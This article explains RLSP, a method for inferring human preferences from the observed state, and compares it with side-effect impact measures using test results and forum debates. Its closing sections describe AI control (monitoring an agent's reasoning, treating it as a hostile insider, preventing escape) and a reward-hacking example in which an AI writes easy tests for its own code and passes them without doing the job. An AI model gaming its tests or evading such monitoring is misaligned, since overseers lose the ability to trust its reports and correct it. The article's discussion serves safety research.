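Each test environment had a true reward and a specified reward that usually left out part of the true one. The researchers measured the true reward the robot collected as a fraction of the most it could expect. They compared RLSP with three other methods: one that followed the specified reward alone, one that penalized any change in the features of the observed state, and one that used relative reachability with an inaction baseline. If a method had a trade-off between the task and other considerations, they tuned it separately for that method. In the main comparison, RLSP also knew where Alice had started.

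| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for any deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apples | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
| Batteries, hard | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
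| Far-away vase | Succeeded in reaching the door but broke the vase | Succeeded | Succeeded | Broke the vase |

In the first room, RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot walked around the vase in its path. Because most of the routes Alice could have taken crossed carpets, RLSP also inferred a small positive weight on standing on carpets, which was wrong but harmless here.

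The toy train moves around a track by itself and breaks if the robot steps on it. The method that penalized any deviation broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays still while a moving one keeps changing the features. Relative reachability avoided this because breaking the train is irreversible, and RLSP avoided it because Alice had left the train intact. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, which didn't help explain the observed state because the train moves by itself.

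For the apple test, the researchers set the specified reward to zero. The room had three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. RLSP inferred that apples in the basket were good and apples on the trees were bad, and the robot began to harvest apples. A penalty can only discourage actions, so neither penalty method could have given the robot this task. Shah and his co-authors weren't sure they wanted a robot to learn tasks this way, because it might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice had set.

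The battery test involved a change that Alice wanted. The train would stop after ten steps unless it got a new battery, and one of the two original batteries was already gone. In the easy version, the specified reward covered keeping the train running and standing at the purple door, while in the hard version it covered only standing at the door. Both penalty methods counted using up a battery as a side effect. With either method, the robot kept the train running in the easy version if the penalty was small enough, but it had no reason to in the hard version. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train running, and the robot left the door just long enough to deliver the battery. RLSP also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the room would look nearly the same whether she wanted to get rid of batteries or run the train.

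The last test was designed to show a limitation. The vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but directly in the robot's way. As in the example where Alice never passes the vase, its survival revealed almost nothing about her preferences, so the robot walked through it.

On the three tests that only required avoiding damage, relative reachability succeeded every time and RLSP failed once. RLSP's advantage came from the apples and the batteries, where the robot had to do something that the specified reward left out or that a penalty discouraged. Shah and colleagues built these environments to demonstrate their method's properties, so the table doesn't show how often each situation arises in practice. They also supplied the features by hand. They cited AUP but didn't test it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*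 (2022), notes that AUP doesn't assume or model another agent in the environment, whereas RLSP learns only from what another agent has already done.

### When Alice's past is uncertain

A real robot will rarely know where Alice started, so the researchers repeated the tests with a uniform prior, which treats every state as an equally likely starting point. The robot now avoided the far-away vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase was now evidence that she preferred not to break it.

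The opposite happened in the first room, where the inferred weight on broken vases became smaller because many of the newly possible starting points gave Alice no occasion to break the vase. The two-Alice example shows both effects. Suppose her route was equally likely to have passed the vase five times or not at all. If the vase is intact, the probability that she cares is then 60 per cent. That is less than the 94 per cent when the robot knows she passed it, but more than the 50 per cent when it knows she didn't.

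The wider range of pasts also corrected the mistake about carpets, since many of those pasts involved no carpet crossing. RLSP still harvested the apples and delivered the battery, although it inferred a weaker interest in apples because some might have been in the basket from the start.

The designer also has to tell RLSP how long Alice has been acting ($T$). The researchers tested wrong values of $T$, again with a uniform prior over her starting point. When $T$ was too small, performance got worse, because one or two actions could have served many different goals. In the worst cases, the robot did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone.

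If $T$ was too large, RLSP still learned what not to do, but it learned less about what Alice wanted done. A vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice protects it. But two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that she hardly cares about apples, since she had time to pick many more. In the battery test, the train's remaining charge showed that Alice had put in its battery two steps before the robot arrived. If she had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to do this, and hardly any reward function explains that.

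## Whether learning from the state can replace an impact measure

In a February 2019 forum post explaining RLSP, Shah compared it with impact measures. This confused one reader, who had taken the main point of an impact measure to be preventing catastrophe, which RLSP didn't aim to do. The reader asked what would prevent a catastrophe in an AI system that used RLSP. Shah replied that he had written the post partly to say that he didn't see RLSP as a drop-in replacement for an impact measure, even though it might look like one. He thought that preventing catastrophe would depend more on the rest of the AI system. He also thought it was important that the state of the world contains information about people's preferences, but he had no account of how this would lead to solving AI safety.

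### What RLSP gives up and what it gains

Shah's three requirements for an impact measure are objectivity, safety and usefulness. RLSP doesn't meet the first, because its purpose is to find out what people value, and Shah didn't claim that it meets the second. He wanted to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about people's preferences without giving a robot's overseers more work. He expected RLSP to improve usefulness, since a robot that knows which changes people want doesn't have to avoid them.

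Another reader thought the robot might not need to simulate the past. People keep their surroundings orderly, so a robot could avoid creating disorder, and it would walk around the vase because the shards would be hard to reassemble. Shah replied that this was another impact measure. He said that almost everything people want done, and many things they don't care about, are irreversible or create disorder. He expected such a penalty to stop an AI system from doing anything as interesting as replacing a chief executive. He thought, though, that simulating the past was probably not the best way to extract preferences from the state.

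He also warned against giving a superintelligent agent the inferred preferences as its goal. Unless the algorithm has a good model of people's mistakes, it will treat the results of those mistakes as things they wanted, and it can't do better than they did. By December 2020 he also no longer agreed with the broader idea that a superintelligent system would maximize some utility function, so that the task was to learn the right one from human behaviour. He told AXRP (2020) that his first project at CHAI had assumed this.

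Shah imagined using RLSP in AI systems that follow human norms. These systems would have enough common sense to behave normally in human society while speeding up technological progress and helping people make better decisions. People could put off the harder problem of building an AI that pursues their values outside their control. When the first reader pressed him about catastrophe, Shah suggested that a norm-following AI wouldn't do anything too crazy, but added that RLSP solved none of the theoretical problems with building one.

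The state of the world is a good source for such norms because people rarely think to mention them. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah extended the intact-vase argument to glasses of liquid. Even a machine that knew physics but had never encountered people, he said, could conclude from the unspilled glasses that somebody wants the liquid to stay in them. His dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, analyses the problem mathematically and concludes that the observed state is especially informative about what a robot should leave unchanged, which people are also likely to leave out of a specified reward.

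### Whether safety should depend on learning values

In his 2018 list of properties, Turner argued that impact measures are useful to the extent that we expect attempts to give AI the right values to fail. If an impact measure relies on learned values, a failure to learn the right ones can also disable the measure. Suppose an AI system learns the wrong values one time in ten, and a value-agnostic penalty fails to contain it one time in five. If the failures are independent, both happen one time in 50. If the penalty uses the same learned values, it could fail whenever they are wrong, so both failures could happen one time in ten.

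Although Turner no longer endorses the list as a way to grade impact measures, this argument doesn't depend on the rest of it. The argument gives designers a reason to want a value-agnostic penalty, but it doesn't resolve Shah's doubt about whether anybody can build one that leaves the agent useful.

A 2019 forum discussion, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, makes the more modest argument that designers might be able to limit how much an agent reduces access to the outcomes people would prefer, even if it hasn't learned which outcomes those are. Inferring preferences requires assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, so keeping the ability to pursue the right goal may be more feasible than guaranteeing that the agent learns it.

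One difficulty is that relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent can do. A robot that locks Alice out of her house can still reach every state of the house it could before, but Alice can't. For the argument to work, the agent has to keep options open for people or let them use its abilities.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, were also doubtful about leaving values out entirely, arguing that current measures still need some notion of which impacts are good or bad. For example, the stray weather effects that Filan described usually don't matter, but a hurricane would. An agent that predicts these effects in more detail has more reason to do nothing, and restricting its predictions would make it worse at avoiding harm. They described a penalty on change as a coarse approximation to the part of the reward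 that covers how an agent should treat its surroundings. RLSP tries to infer that part directly.

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), Turner and his co-authors derived a side-effect penalty from uncertainty about values. They assumed that the agent has an imperfect reward now and will learn the true objective later. Its best strategy is then to trade off this reward against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks.

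The far-away vase, which RLSP broke because its survival revealed almost nothing about Alice, shows how this could help. Suppose that breaking the vase saves the robot 0.2, and that a broken vase is equally likely to be worth −2 or +2 to Alice. If the robot will never find out which, the two possibilities cancel out, so it gains 0.2 on average by breaking the vase. If Alice will tell it later, waiting is better because the robot can then break the vase for a gain of 2 if she wants that and leave it alone if she doesn't, which is worth 1 on average.

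Shah's dissertation uses a similar model, in which the robot has to maximize a reward function that only the human knows. The robot forms an initial belief about that function from the observed state and updates it as it interacts with the human. Shah needed the further information from this interaction to overcome "status quo bias", his term for the inferred reward's tendency to favor the observed state. The two approaches are compatible in such a model, because the robot can use the state to work out what matters to Alice and has a reason to keep its options open where the state reveals nothing.

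In the 2019 discussion, a reader suggested combining RLSP with inverse reward design, which treats a designer's written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment. Shah thought the two would fit together. Designers could use inverse reward design during training to get a range of plausible rewards, and RLSP could start from that range in the real world.

### Where RLSP's assumptions fail

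Shah's forum post gave several reasons why RLSP could not be relied on in the real world. One, which he credited to Filan, is that people need some conditions they have never had to maintain. Evolution adapted us to the air we breathe, so we put little effort into keeping its composition stable. RLSP might infer that we don't care about the atmosphere, or that we want it to contain more carbon dioxide. This is a serious problem for using RLSP to prevent catastrophes, because people's survival depends on such conditions.

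RLSP also needs an accurate model of the dynamics. If the robot can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it will infer that Alice wants her vase to be dusty. A robot with no model of the dynamics could still try to preserve whatever is common, but it might then stop people from putting warning signs near cliffs, since most cliffs don't have them. Shah wasn't too worried about this requirement, because dynamics are facts about the world and he expected powerful AI systems to understand them well.

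Shah was less sure about how to treat the choice of features. If a reward function could assign any number to any state, RLSP would typically learn a useless one that gives 1 to the observed state and 0 to everything else. A short list of sensible features prevents this, but he didn't know whether such a list is more like a fact about the world or a statement of values. The hand-written features in the gridworld tests already included the number of broken vases, so the robot only had to learn whether broken vases were good or bad.

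Another assumption is that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives. If it arrives the day before she moves house, it might infer that she likes having boxes in her living room. Shah and his co-authors had taken this assumption from a standard IRL method and didn't notice the mistake until they had nearly finished. The assumption worked well enough in their tests that they didn't redo the work. On TalkRL, Shah mentioned that the robot could instead treat the observed state as a moment drawn from behaviour that continues indefinitely. It could then explain the boxes as a step in a longer plan.

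RLSP also assumes that one person with fixed preferences produced the observed state, but billions of people affect the world and want different things. If one person in an office keeps opening a window and another keeps closing it, a closed window may show only who touched it last. Shah also cited Armstrong's view that human values are underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation.

These assumptions affect how far we can compare RLSP with impact measures. Shah didn't test RLSP in the environments that Krakovna and her colleagues had built for relative reachability, because no person had been acting in them, so it would probably have failed. He considered this a shortcoming of the tests, since people have already been acting in the real world and RLSP relies on that. If the environments were made realistic, he expected a version of RLSP with good learned features and unlimited computing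 power to solve most of them.

### Whether watching people would work better

The reader who had asked about catastrophe also asked how RLSP compared with large-scale IRL, such as inferring preferences from recording devices attached to many people for months or years. Shah said IRL should do better over the same period because it has far more data. The reader pointed out that the periods needn't be the same, since simulating more years of the past might take fewer resources than recording more years of behaviour, and extra recordings would eventually add little.

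Shah still suspected that large-scale IRL would do significantly better. He thought RLSP was more fragile because slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the available actions lead to big errors in the inferred reward. RLSP's reward captures fewer of the things people care about, but it mostly favours keeping things the same, so he thought an agent that pursued it single-mindedly might do less damage. He nevertheless expected both methods to give bad results if an agent simply maximized the reward they produced.

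### Simulating the past with neural networks

Shah had hoped to find out whether an algorithm could learn good features without human help. Lindner, Shah and colleagues tried this with Deep RLSP. The original algorithm requires a list of every possible state, which is impossible to make for a robot whose joints can take any angle and speed. Deep RLSP instead works backwards from the observed state to generate a sample of possible pasts.

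It does this with two neural networks. One guesses which action the person has just taken, given the state they ended up in. The other guesses the state before that action. Alternating between them produces a possible past, one step at a time. From the beginning of that past, the algorithm then simulates forwards, choosing actions as someone with the currently guessed reward would. It adjusts the reward weights by

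$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\phi_{\text{backward}} - \phi_{\text{forward}})$$

Here $\phi_{\text{backward}}$ and $\phi_{\text{forward}}$ are the average feature totals from the two sets of simulations, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. As in the original algorithm, the weight on broken vases falls if someone with the guessed reward would have broken more vases than were broken in the reconstructed pasts. The weights stop changing when the two averages match. The algorithm starts with one-step pasts and gradually lengthens them, because errors in the two networks build up over longer simulations.

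Another network learns the features by compressing each state into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. Lindner and his colleagues learned the features separately from the reward because one observed state contains too little information to learn both. This way of learning features couldn't work in the original gridworlds, where a door is just a location and nothing marks it as important, so they supplied the features by hand. With those features, Deep RLSP recovered the right behaviour wherever the original algorithm had.

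The main tests used simulated robots: a pendulum that has to stay upright, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. The researchers first trained a policy on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP 1, 10 or 50 states from that policy's behaviour, but not the reward. They compared Deep RLSP with AverageFeatures and GAIL. AverageFeatures, a simpler method, ignored the past and rewarded the robot for resembling the observed states. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed.

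| Task and number of observed states | Policy that supplied the states | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pendulum, 1 | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forward, 1 | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah running forward, 10 | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backward, 1 | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling, 1 | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

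Each score for the three methods is an average of three runs, and some runs differed widely. The variation is too large to tell whether Deep RLSP or AverageFeatures did better at running forward from one state. AverageFeatures clearly did better at running backward from one state, so simulating the past did not help with running. Lindner and colleagues concluded that a single state specifies running very well, since it includes each joint's speed as well as its position.

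Deep RLSP's pendulum score is an average of very different results. Its standard error of 299 implies that one run scored about 900 and the other two close to zero. The pendulum also falls so quickly under random actions that the training data would never have included it balanced. The researchers therefore added recordings of an expert policy, which gave the algorithm more than a single state to learn from.

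The better evidence for simulating the past comes from two skills with no written reward, which the researchers judged mainly by watching videos. In the first, the cheetah moves slowly forward while balancing on its front leg, and only Deep RLSP and GAIL came close to this. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move forward, though it sometimes fell over. GAIL balanced on the front leg and head but barely moved forward, and with 10 or 50 examples it no longer balanced at all. The second skill was jumping in big leaps. Deep RLSP hopped erratically when it learned from one state and needed 50 to come close to the original. The researchers suspected that a single state of the cheetah in mid-air doesn't contain enough information about the jump.

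None of these simulated-robot tests measured side effects. The researchers suggested that Deep RLSP could learn to avoid side effects, but they focused on teaching behaviour that is hard to specify. There is more direct evidence for AUP, from the SafeLife tests that Turner and colleagues reported in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

The observed states also came from policies trained to do one thing well, whereas a real room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it. Lindner and colleagues used this example to explain why the state can't completely replace other information about what people want. They also found the backward-running networks hard to train. They thought this could be a significant barrier to practical use, but hoped progress in deep learning would help.

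### Shah's more recent views

In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Shah didn't mention impact measures or learning from the state. He said he had seen no compelling argument that AI will turn against people by default, though he found it plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. He thought ordinary alignment methods had a good chance of working. His team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, because he doesn't think anyone can identify every problem with superintelligence in advance.

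Shah's approach to preventing harm from a misaligned system is to restrict and monitor it. Google DeepMind would treat an AI agent as a possibly hostile insider. The agent would have its own identity and few permissions, and it would have to justify each further permission in writing. A monitor would read its reasoning and pass suspicious cases to people. Shah expected arguments based on such measures to be the main case, in the medium term, that Google's Gemini models won't cause harm by escaping human control. These measures could do the job the reader asked about in 2019, and they don't require the agent to have learned the right values.

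Shah also described a training method from Google DeepMind that trades some usefulness for safety. Suppose an AI system writes easy tests for its own code and then writes code that passes them without doing the job. Training that rewards only the final result can encourage both steps. DeepMind's method scores each step separately, according to how good an overseer expects it to be for the future, so the system gains nothing by preparing a trick that the overseer wouldn't recognize. The overseer may also reject a brilliant plan because they can't see why it would work, and Shah accepted that the method loses some performance as a result. He thought designers could recover part of it by having the AI system explain its plans. He also guessed that for current models the more detailed feedback might improve performance overall, although people would have to supply much more of it.
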